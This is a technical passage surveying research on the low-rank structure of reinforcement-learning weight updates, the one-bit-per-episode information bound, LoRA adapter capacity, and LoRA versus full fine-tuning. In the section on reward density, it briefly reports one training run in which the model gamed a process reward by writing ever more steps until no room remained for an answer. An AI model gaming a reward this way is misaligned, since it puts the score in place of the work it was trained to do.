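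A strong top direction also doesn't mean the model learned anything useful. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the DPO pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, this model favoured the better answer 51% of the time, against 65% after normal DPO. Yet the stable rank of its update was almost the same (5.5% against 5.3%). Training on Wikipedia articles with shuffled words produced the most concentrated update of all, with 9% of its energy in one direction.

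The comparison of 97% with 99.6% is for SFT. The study includes only one example of reinforcement learning, the final stage of OLMo 2 1B, and Altaf draws no conclusion from it. The update in that stage was so small that only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on reinforcement learning in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They plotted the singular values of RLVR updates and found a similar shape, with one large value followed by a long, slowly declining tail that holds almost all the energy. They did not compare these values with noise, so it is unclear whether RLVR updates are more or less concentrated than those from SFT.

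### Keeping only the strongest direction

Cai and colleagues tested how much of a model's improvement depends on the top direction. They applied singular value decomposition to each ΔW, kept only the strongest piece σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and added a rescaled version of it to the original weights:

W' = W + α σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where α = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the total energy, so scaling by α makes the rank-1 update as large as the full one. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the top direction accounted for an average of 19.3% of the update's norm, or roughly 4% of its energy, compared with the 0.1% of energy expected in a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Since 19.3% is about a fifth of the norm, α is about 5, and the rank-1 model moves about five times as far in this direction as training did. According to Ye and colleagues, the top direction is too small to have an effect without this rescaling.

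The results depended strongly on the training method. "Relative accuracy" is the rebuilt model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems divided by the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training method | Top direction's share of the norm | Relative accuracy, top direction only | Relative accuracy, top half of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62.3% | 88.3% |
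| Distillation on the model's own answers | 10.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| Distillation on a stronger model's answers | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Across the reinforcement learning models, which had 7 to 32 billion weights, the average relative accuracy was 99.17%. With GRPO and RLOO, another policy gradient method, the rank-1 model did slightly better than the fully trained one. In early checkpoints, the rank-1 model did slightly worse.

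Relative accuracy overstates how much of the gain a rebuilt model keeps, because the original model can already solve many of the problems. For example, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen3-8B-Base at 73.9% on the MATH test before RLVR and 88.5% after it. On those figures, the untrained model would have a relative accuracy of 84%, and a rebuilt model with a relative accuracy of 99% would still have kept about 94% of the gain.

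A simple poker game gives clearer evidence, because the model began with almost no skill. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model through self-play, and its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. The rank-1 version reached 62%.

The low scores for SFT need a different explanation, because a relative accuracy of 2.5% is far below what the original model would get. The rank-1 update must have damaged the model. One possible reason is the size of the SFT update. Its average norm was 10.75, compared with 0.01 for DAPO, so the rescaling put a much larger change into a single direction.

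The SFT model reached a relative accuracy of only 46.8% even with 90% of its directions restored. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Altaf, who removed the weakest 17% of directions from the full post-training update of a small Qwen3 model and found no measurable loss on 300 school mathematics problems. The claim that rank-1 dominance is special to reinforcement learning therefore rests on a comparison that other differences may distort.

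The top direction may work mainly by changing how the model begins its solutions. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens (about one sentence) of the rank-1 model's solutions and had the original model continue them. The original model's accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. If the original model can already solve the problems given the right start, it makes sense that a small change in the weights is enough.

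### Growth along a straight line

Cai and colleagues also report that the top direction evolves linearly during training. For each weight matrix, they fitted a line between the vector u₁ at successive checkpoints and the model's accuracy at those checkpoints, rather than the number of training steps. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. Attention matrices generally fitted less well than MLP matrices, and some followed irregular paths.

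This fit is weak evidence because the method first searches for the combination of coordinates that best tracks accuracy. With d coordinates and T checkpoints, unrelated random vectors would give an R² of roughly d/(d + T), which is 0.95 for 4,096 coordinates and 200 checkpoints.

Predicting later checkpoints is a better test. Cai and colleagues used the trend from early checkpoints to predict the final update, a method they call AlphaRL. The table shows average scores on six reasoning tests for Qwen3-8B-Base.

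| Method | Trained for 40% of the steps | Predicted from the first 10% | Predicted from the first 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 46.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 43.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The predictions from 40% of training are good, but those from 10% are much worse. Wei and colleagues confirmed this in a comparison where AlphaRL used 15% to 20% of the steps and scored 3.5 to 4.8 points lower on MATH than full training.

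Their own method, RELEX, did better with the same number of steps. It scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on three models, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. RELEX also uses a "rank-1" approximation, but of a different matrix, which Wei and colleagues build by flattening the whole ΔW at each checkpoint into one row and stacking the rows. They then find the single direction that best describes all the rows. The distance along it grew almost linearly with the number of steps, with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices.

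A rank-1 path of this kind doesn't determine the rank of ΔW. If training added the same small, full-rank diagonal matrix at every step, the path would be straight, but every update along it would have full rank. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that extrapolating the weights reaches the usual performance 6.1 times faster. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that the update grows steadily, at least in mathematics training.

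### Whether updates avoid the principal directions

The strongest direction of an update need not be a principal direction of the pretrained matrix, and may be one that the matrix hardly uses. Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR changes weights mainly outside the principal directions, while SFT targets them. They explain this with a "three-gate" theory, in which the first gate limits how far the model can move in a step, the second determines where it goes, and the third is rounding.

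The first gate uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Zhu and colleagues treat one step of reinforcement learning as an attempt to match an improved set of probabilities, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

P(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The constant β controls how strongly the reward counts. They prove that, for a small step, the new model is essentially no further from the old one than this target is. They then convert the limit on behaviour into a limit on the weights. If the KL divergence is at most K, the length of the step is at most about

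√(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the weights move. Curvature here means how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to a change in the weights. For K = 0.005, a step can be 0.1 long in a direction with a curvature of 1, but only 0.01 long where the curvature is 100.

For methods such as DAPO that have no KL penalty, the proof assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio within a fixed range. But clipping only removes the incentive to move further, so a ratio can still leave that range. The proof's limit also applies only to a single step, and in a DAPO run that Zhu and colleagues tracked, the divergence from the original model kept growing throughout training.

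The second gate starts from standard theorems about adding a small matrix to a larger one. No singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. The space spanned by the top k directions can rotate only slightly, with

sin(angle) ≤ (largest singular value of ΔW) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of W. These bounds are correct, but they hold for any small update, including a random one or a small SFT update. They don't show that reinforcement learning prefers some directions over others.

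Zhu and colleagues argue for that part of the theory but do not prove it. They reason that a limit on KL favours directions of low curvature, and that the principal directions have high curvature. A limit on KL does allow longer steps where the curvature is low, but the steps the model takes still depend on the gradient. Measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation, so they used a substitute called principal weights. To find these, they rebuilt each matrix from its top k directions and selected the entries that were largest in the result.

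They then tested the theory in several ways:

**Singular values and rotation.** Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely changed the singular values of the weight matrices in three Qwen-based models and rotated their top directions only slightly. SFT changed both much more. The singular values and top directions were also stable in models trained as agents and in models trained on human preferences. But the study did not compare updates of equal size, and smaller updates cause less change. Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B, each as large as the model's real post-training update. The effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to about 5%. So an update in harmful random directions can leave the spectrum nearly unchanged. The real update changed the effective rank by less, 0.13%, but it came from a whole post-training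 process, not from reinforcement learning alone.

**Overlap with principal weights.** RLVR visibly changed fewer principal weights than would be expected by chance. The theory implies this, but principal weights also tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights, so the test would probably give a similar result even if training changed every weight by the same small amount.

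Zhu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-weight model while freezing half the weights in its matrices. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics tests was 57.4 with full training, 53.8 when they trained only the principal half, and 55.4 when they trained only the other half. This supports the theory more directly because it measures performance instead of counting visible changes. Rounding could still contribute to the difference, since small changes to large weights take longer to affect the model's answers.

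The rotation experiment, in which the overlap between runs fell to chance, cannot test whether updates avoid principal directions. Rotating a weight matrix also rotates its principal directions. The updates could rotate in the same way and still avoid those directions, while changing different individual weights.

The bound on each step is therefore proved under stated assumptions, while the avoidance of principal directions is an observed pattern with a plausible explanation that later theory has not proved. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a single fixed vector can reproduce much of the effect of training if little of that effect lies in the principal directions. The theorem assumes this pattern rather than deriving it from the RLVR objective. The condition also isn't necessary, since a fixed vector can work equally well inside the principal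 directions. The experiments in *ISO* (2026) indicate that preserving the singular values is not enough for good training, because the way the remaining freedom is used also matters.

### What is low-rank about the update

The directions below the top one also matter for a model's other abilities. Ye and colleagues discarded them in five released reasoning models, and scores on those abilities fell in most cases. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with DAPO, the score fell from 53.4 to 46.7 on instruction following, from 86.5 to 83.4 on general knowledge and from 86.6 to 82.2 on safety questions. But one Qwen3 model improved at following instructions, and a Llama model whose training had also included SFT improved on three of the four tests.

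Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's general abilities. Alternatively, the top direction may do damage when it is scaled to several times its trained strength. Testing it at its trained strength would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the rank-1 model is not equivalent to the fully trained one, even when their mathematics scores match.

They also applied the restriction during training, replacing the accumulated update with its rank-1 part every ten steps of GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. The models earned lower rewards in training but did almost as well on test problems. Their safety scores clearly fell.

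A rank-1 adapter does not necessarily learn the same direction as full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues trained one with GRPO and found that its cosine similarity to the top direction of the full update was close to zero (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The output sides (the columns u₁) were more closely aligned than the input sides (the rows v₁ᵀ). Full fine-tuning also varies between runs. When Altaf ran DPO twice with different seeds and data samples, the cosine similarity between the two updates was only 0.084, although their strongest directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

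"Low-rank" poorly describes the update from full fine-tuning, because most of the update's energy is in a long tail of weaker directions outside the few strong ones. The term better describes the change needed to score well on the training task, since one sufficiently strong direction is often enough. Different training runs can use different directions. The evidence for this comes mostly from mathematics tasks, and the losses in instruction following and safety are a reason not to assume that it holds for behaviour in general.

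## How much information an episode carries, and how much an adapter can hold

If one strong direction is often enough to score well on the training task, this may be because reinforcement learning gives the model little to store. Thinking Machines Lab expected very small adapters to work because each episode provides only about one bit of information, and even a rank-1 adapter can store more than training provides at that rate. The one-bit figure comes from a short proof. In 2026, another group measured how much an adapter can store.

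### The one-bit bound

The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of an uncertain outcome is the average number of bits needed to record it, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

The uncertain quantity here is the reward function R, which determines each answer's score. In training on mathematics problems, not knowing R amounts to not knowing the correct answers. The proof gives an upper limit on how much a single update can reveal about R, given everything that happened earlier in training.

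The update from one sampled answer is

G = S × Adv, where S = ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

S, the score vector, has one entry for every trainable weight. Adv, the advantage, is a single number. Then

```
I(G; R | history)  ≤  I(S, Adv; R | history)
                   =  I(S; R | history) + I(Adv; R | S, history)
                   =  I(Adv; R | S, history)
                   ≤  H(Adv | history)
```

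The first line holds by the data processing inequality, because G is a product of S and Adv and so cannot carry more information about R than they do together. The second line splits that information into what S carries and what Adv adds to it. S carries none, because the model writes its answer before anything scores it, using weights that depend only on the history. The advantage can add no more than its own entropy.

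If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, which is one bit when B is 2. The entries of S, which may number in the billions, add no information about the reward function, so this limit is the same for a model of any size.

In GRPO, each answer's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group, so bits are easier to count for the whole group. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the limit for k answers to one prompt at k times the entropy of a single reward.

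Replaying a training run illustrates the bound. Someone who has the starting model, the prompts, the training software and its random seed needs only the list of rewards to reproduce every update exactly. For a run with 320,000 right-or-wrong rewards, that list fits in 40 kilobytes, even if the run changed billions of weights.

### One bit is a ceiling

A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the entropy of the reward is

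H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Entropy of one reward | Chance that eight answers all score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100), but successes are rare and each failure carries almost none. The values for success and failure are swapped at 99%, and likewise at 90% compared with 10%.

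A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing, however many answers it writes. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes several methods that deal with this by selecting prompts whose answers get different scores, and one, RL-ZVP, that tries to recover a signal from groups with identical scores.

### The count for two training runs

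In its experiment on the MATH dataset, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 problems and sampled 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the run provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about three million trainable parameters, or roughly nine per bit.

The true figure is probably much lower, because answers to the same problem share information. Suppose the 32 answers to a problem end in five different results. Their rewards can only show which of the five is right, or that none is, so they carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. For 10,000 such problems, the total would be at most about 26,000 bits.

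DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for much longer. Thinking Machines Lab counted 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million episodes, which carry at most 5.3 million bits. Even on the much smaller Llama model, a rank-2 adapter would have more than 5.3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab therefore predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

SFT provides much more information because the model learns from every token. Language models typically need about one bit per token to encode text of this kind, so 10,000 solutions of 500 tokens each would contain about five million bits. Memorizing the solutions word for word would require storing all of that, but learning the skill they demonstrate should take less.

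The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning in information per token grows with the length of an episode. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits per token late in pretraining. With reasoning chains of over 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A right-or-wrong label for training a monitor also carries at most one bit, but the text the monitor judges can be much shorter.

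### Measuring how much an adapter can store

Comparing bits with parameters only works if each parameter can store a reasonable amount of information. Thinking Machines Lab relied on an earlier estimate of two bits per parameter, which came from whole models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) directly measured how much adapters can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*

They trained adapters to memorize random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely options. A token of this kind carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. There is no grammar or pattern to learn, and one sequence reveals nothing about another. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information that it stored about that sequence:

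memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ P(sequence)), or zero if this is negative

For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode the sequence, so it has memorized 640 bits. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total memorized barely rose, and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity. A rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits when its training data contained 1.4 million, and only 653,000 when the data contained 5.8 million. The measured memorization stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence on sequences outside the training data.

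The longest runs used a small model with 2.2 million parameters:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

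Adapters store somewhat less information per parameter than whole models do, but measurements support the estimate of two bits. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amounts were still rising when training stopped. Tan and colleagues did not test models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, but if the same rate holds there, its rank-1 adapter can store about six million bits, almost 19 times the limit for the MATH run.

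How much an adapter stored depended heavily on where it was placed. With about 37,000 parameters each, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On the smaller Qwen model, an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while an attention adapter of similar size stored only 0.53. Part of this gap may come from training difficulties, since the attention adapter stored nothing at a learning rate three times higher.

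The frozen model also affects how much an adapter can store, but through the scale of its outputs rather than what it learned in pretraining. On a copy of the small model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained version. The random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to rescale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on the pretrained one.

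### What SFT and GRPO store in the same adapter

Capacity is the most an adapter can store, and ordinary training may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on a small Qwen model, once with SFT and once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Both runs made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt on every pass.

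The first task was adding three-digit numbers, which the model could already do 77% of the time. The researchers measured how many fewer bits the model needed to encode the correct answers after training, and compared the reduction on the training problems with the reduction on 2,000 new ones. The difference should reflect what the adapter stored about particular problems, since the general skill helps equally with both sets. Because one set might be easier, they also trained control adapters on other additions and subtracted the difference those adapters showed.

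| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems | 93.5% to 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Extra bits saved on the training problems | 215 | 113 |
| The same measure for the control adapters | 22 | 55 |
| Bits specific to the training problems | about 193 | about 57 |

SFT stored roughly three times as much information about its examples as GRPO did, at about the same accuracy. The ratio is imprecise because there were only three runs per method and the SFT controls had a standard deviation of 36 bits. Each method also used its standard settings, so SFT's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Both amounts are far below the adapter's capacity of several million bits.

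The second task gave a clearer result. Most of its questions asked for a detail from a personnel record in the prompt, but the researchers also planted secrets that appeared in no prompt. One question, for example, asked for a fictitious user's code, and the model could only have learned the answer, 49, in training. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on the questions about personnel records.

SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. It stored more of a secret that was repeated in the training set. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret, the adapter stored 4.5 when the secret appeared once and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. By the same measure, GRPO stored no information about any of the secrets.

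The one-bit argument would suggest this result for the eight-digit secrets, because the model never guessed one correctly and so was never rewarded. For the two-digit secrets, the adapter learned far less than the limit allows. When such a secret appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which up to ten were correct. A single correct guess is enough to identify the secret, yet the adapter still needed an average of 8.9 bits to encode each one, compared with 9.1 before training and 6.6 for a uniform random guess. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have made more use of the information in the reward.

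### Large changes from little information

The bound limits what an update can reveal about the reward function, but not how far the weights move or how much the model's behaviour changes. If a model can already write in English and French, one bit is enough to choose between them, but switching to French changes every word it writes.

Random rewards show this most clearly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a reward decided by a coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct. They then trained OLMo-2 7B on arithmetic with such rewards, starting from checkpoints saved at different points before post-training. From one checkpoint with an accuracy of 13.5%, eight runs gained an average of 26.8 percentage points, and four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

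Results like these were unusual. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Large variation makes sense because, when the reward is unrelated to the answer, the policy gradient averages to zero and each run drifts in a direction set largely by chance. Picking the best run afterwards also uses the correct answers from the test, so the averages are fairer evidence.

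How much this drift can improve a model depends on the starting checkpoint. Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same answers, with the same random rewards and the same initial LoRA weights. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which may amplify behaviors the model already has. Others suspect that the test problems were in the pretraining data, since the model could complete 54.6% of them from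 the first 60% of the text. A third group thinks wrong rewards harm stronger models less.

Training can also bring out information unrelated to the reward. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded models for answering harmless factual questions. Afterwards, it was easier to extract email addresses the models had memorized, although the new training data contained no personal information.

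Training may also store information about the prompts in the weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen model trained with PPO, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training, a change of about 20 bits each. The comparison covers only training questions, so part of the rise may come from the model learning what such questions generally look like. The one-bit bound does not apply in either case, because the text of a question is not information about the reward function.

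### Whole answers and the noise in them

A one-bit reward can reinforce an answer of thousands of tokens, which is how Tan and colleagues explain GRPO's 57 bits. The model already solved most of the additions, so it repeatedly sampled the correct answers, and each reward strengthened the whole answer.

An update therefore contains information about the reward, but also much about the wording and accidental choices of the sampled answers. An adapter that had to store all of this would need far more than one bit per episode. Morris and colleagues argue that the adapter does not have to store it all, because in RL the model keeps writing new answers. Features that lead to reward are reinforced repeatedly, while unrelated features appear in good and bad answers alike and tend to cancel out. In SFT, the model sees one fixed text with no sign of which parts matter, so it learns the incidental details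 too. Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the results of Tan and colleagues fit it.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which describes itself as speculative, similarly argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to that task. On this account, the few bits are enough only if the starting model is already close to the desired behaviour, and they could not teach it a language from scratch.

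The derivation above also applies to SFT on a model's own successful answers. The model wrote the answers itself, so the only new information about the reward function is which ones passed the filter, again at most one bit per sampled answer. The essay also calls it puzzling that reinforcement learning works better than this kind of SFT, since SFT learns from every token, but those tokens add no further information about the reward function.

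### Why enough capacity may not be enough

The 40-kilobyte list of rewards also shows a gap in the argument from capacity. Recovering the trained model from that list requires rerunning the whole training process. Even if an adapter can hold that many bits, a low-rank change to each matrix may not be able to express what the model learned, and gradient descent may not find such a change if it exists.

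An adapter can train poorly even when it has ample capacity. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments on MATH, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, although the rewards carried few bits of information. Checking whether a small adapter keeps pace with full fine-tuning therefore requires comparing their learning curves.

### Rewards that carry more information

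An episode carries at most about one bit when its only feedback is a single right-or-wrong score at the end. A score with 16 levels could carry up to four bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Scoring parts of an answer raises the limit further. A process reward gives each reasoning step its own score, so an answer with 20 steps and right-or-wrong scores could provide up to 20 bits. On-policy distillation goes down to single tokens. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of a token is

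log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. A token that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does receives a penalty, which can show where a solution started to go wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that this method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, in about 150 steps.

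Not all of the extra information is useful. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that a teacher may penalize tokens only for their style, so its scores add more noise and bias to each update.

If the information in the rewards determines how large an adapter must be, denser rewards should require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO, using three kinds of reward, five LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, and full fine-tuning, with three runs per combination. Accuracy before training was 37.5%.

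| Reward | Scores per answer | Accuracy, rank 1 | Accuracy, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | one | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process (best checkpoint) | one per step | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Distillation | one per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with every reward, and higher ranks brought no consistent improvement. Training with the process reward later collapsed at every rank, because the model learned to collect rewards by writing more and more steps until it ran out of space for an answer.

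The experiment was too small to support Gernitis's conclusion that the results falsify the capacity argument. With only 100 test problems, differences of about five points could be noise. More importantly, the runs may never have filled even the smallest adapter. Each run had 100 steps with 16 answers per step, and no answer could exceed 1,536 tokens, so the teacher scored at most 2.5 million tokens. At roughly one bit per token, that is close to the 2.3 million bits that Tan and colleagues measured a rank-1 adapter storing on a Qwen model of similar size. If the capacity argument is right, rank should make little or no difference in such a short run.

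In Thinking Machines' distillation experiment, which trained on about 300,000 answers, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 6%. However, the adapter was already 13% behind after the earlier SFT stage, so the remaining gap may come from SFT. A fair test of whether dense rewards need a higher rank would have to start both methods from the same model.

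## When a LoRA adapter matches full fine-tuning under reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab trained the same models with LoRA adapters and with full fine-tuning. The adapters matched full fine-tuning, but only with suitable settings, most importantly the right learning rate. Several later studies reported that LoRA underperforms, and most of them used one learning rate for every adapter they compared.

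### Equal peak reward down to rank 1

The main experiments used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. The researchers chose Llama because the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 included material that improves mathematical ability, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

The experiments compared the best results from a sweep of learning rates for each LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. A comparison without such a sweep may only show which method the chosen rate suits. LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of reinforcement learning, and performed well over a wider range of learning rates.

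A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath (about 103,000 mostly harder problems), with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks were almost identical. The adapters also did about as well as full fine-tuning on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which were not in the training data.

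With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, answers grew longer during training, and the models began to backtrack and check their own work. This makes it less likely, at least in mathematics, that the adapters reached the same scores by learning shallower strategies.

### Which matrices need an adapter

Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works poorly. In SFT, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although each had about 250 million trainable weights. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH. Adapting both sets of matrices worked about as well as adapting the MLP matrices alone.

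A possible explanation comes from how training on one token affects another. If a small training step makes token i more likely, the log probability of token j changes in proportion to

K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two tokens' log probabilities. This dot product is a sum over all trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP holds about four fifths of the weights in each layer. An adapter that covers the MLP therefore responds to training examples much as the full model would, while an attention-only adapter leaves out most of the sum.

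### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in both SFT and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab also ran SFT sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated the ratio at 9.8, regardless of model size.

The first training step shows part of the reason. B starts at zero, so changing A has no effect yet and only B matters. Adam moves each entry of B by about the learning rate, η. Take a rank-1 adapter with α = 32 on a matrix with 4,096 inputs. The entries of A start between −1/64 and 1/64, so no entry of the full weight matrix can change by more than

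32 × η × 1/64 = η/2

Full fine-tuning would change each entry by about η, so LoRA needs a higher learning rate to make an equally large change. As B grows, changes to A also begin to matter, and the same learning rate has a larger effect. This fits the researchers' preliminary finding that the best ratio of LoRA's learning rate to full fine-tuning's is closer to 15 in runs of under about 100 steps.

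They could not derive the ratio of ten. Their theoretical analysis gives a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 in this example and would increase with width.

The division by r in LoRA's formula explains why the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. Dividing by r makes the adapter's change to W an average of r rank-1 pieces instead of a sum. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the expected first change is the same at every rank. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their software ignore the rank.

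### Large batches

Large batches can also put LoRA at a disadvantage, but Thinking Machines Lab showed this only for SFT, on 10,000 reasoning examples. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the batch size, and raising the rank did not help. The researchers suspect that the product BA is harder to optimize than a single matrix. If one step changes B by δB and A by δA, the product changes by

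(B + δB)(A + δA) − BA = δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

When a training step changes a LoRA adapter's matrices B and A by δB and δA, their product BA changes by δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA. The gradient accounts for the first two terms but not the third, which grows with the square of the step size. Full fine-tuning has no such term because it updates the weights directly. Larger batches mean fewer steps over the same data, and people often take larger steps to compensate, so the third term could become a problem for LoRA. This may matter little in practice, since both methods did best with small batches.

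### Replications

Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source training software, repeated the reinforcement learning comparison on SmolLM3-3B. It trained a rank-1 adapter at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the full model at 10⁻⁶, each for 500 steps on mathematics problems, and the training reward curves matched. Its guide recommends ranks of 1 to 32 and batches smaller than 32 for reinforcement learning, although the evidence on batch size comes from supervised fine-tuning.

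mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, also reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in SFT and reinforcement learning when there is little data. The best learning rate was again about ten times higher.

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA with on-policy distillation, using the model as its own teacher. The model first reviews a finished attempt and writes a few lines of advice. It then writes new answers without that advice, and scores every token of them with the advice added to its prompt.

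| Model | What they trained | AIME'24 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Every weight | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Every weight | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | LoRA, rank 128 | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | LoRA, rank 64 | 78.3% | 85.1% |

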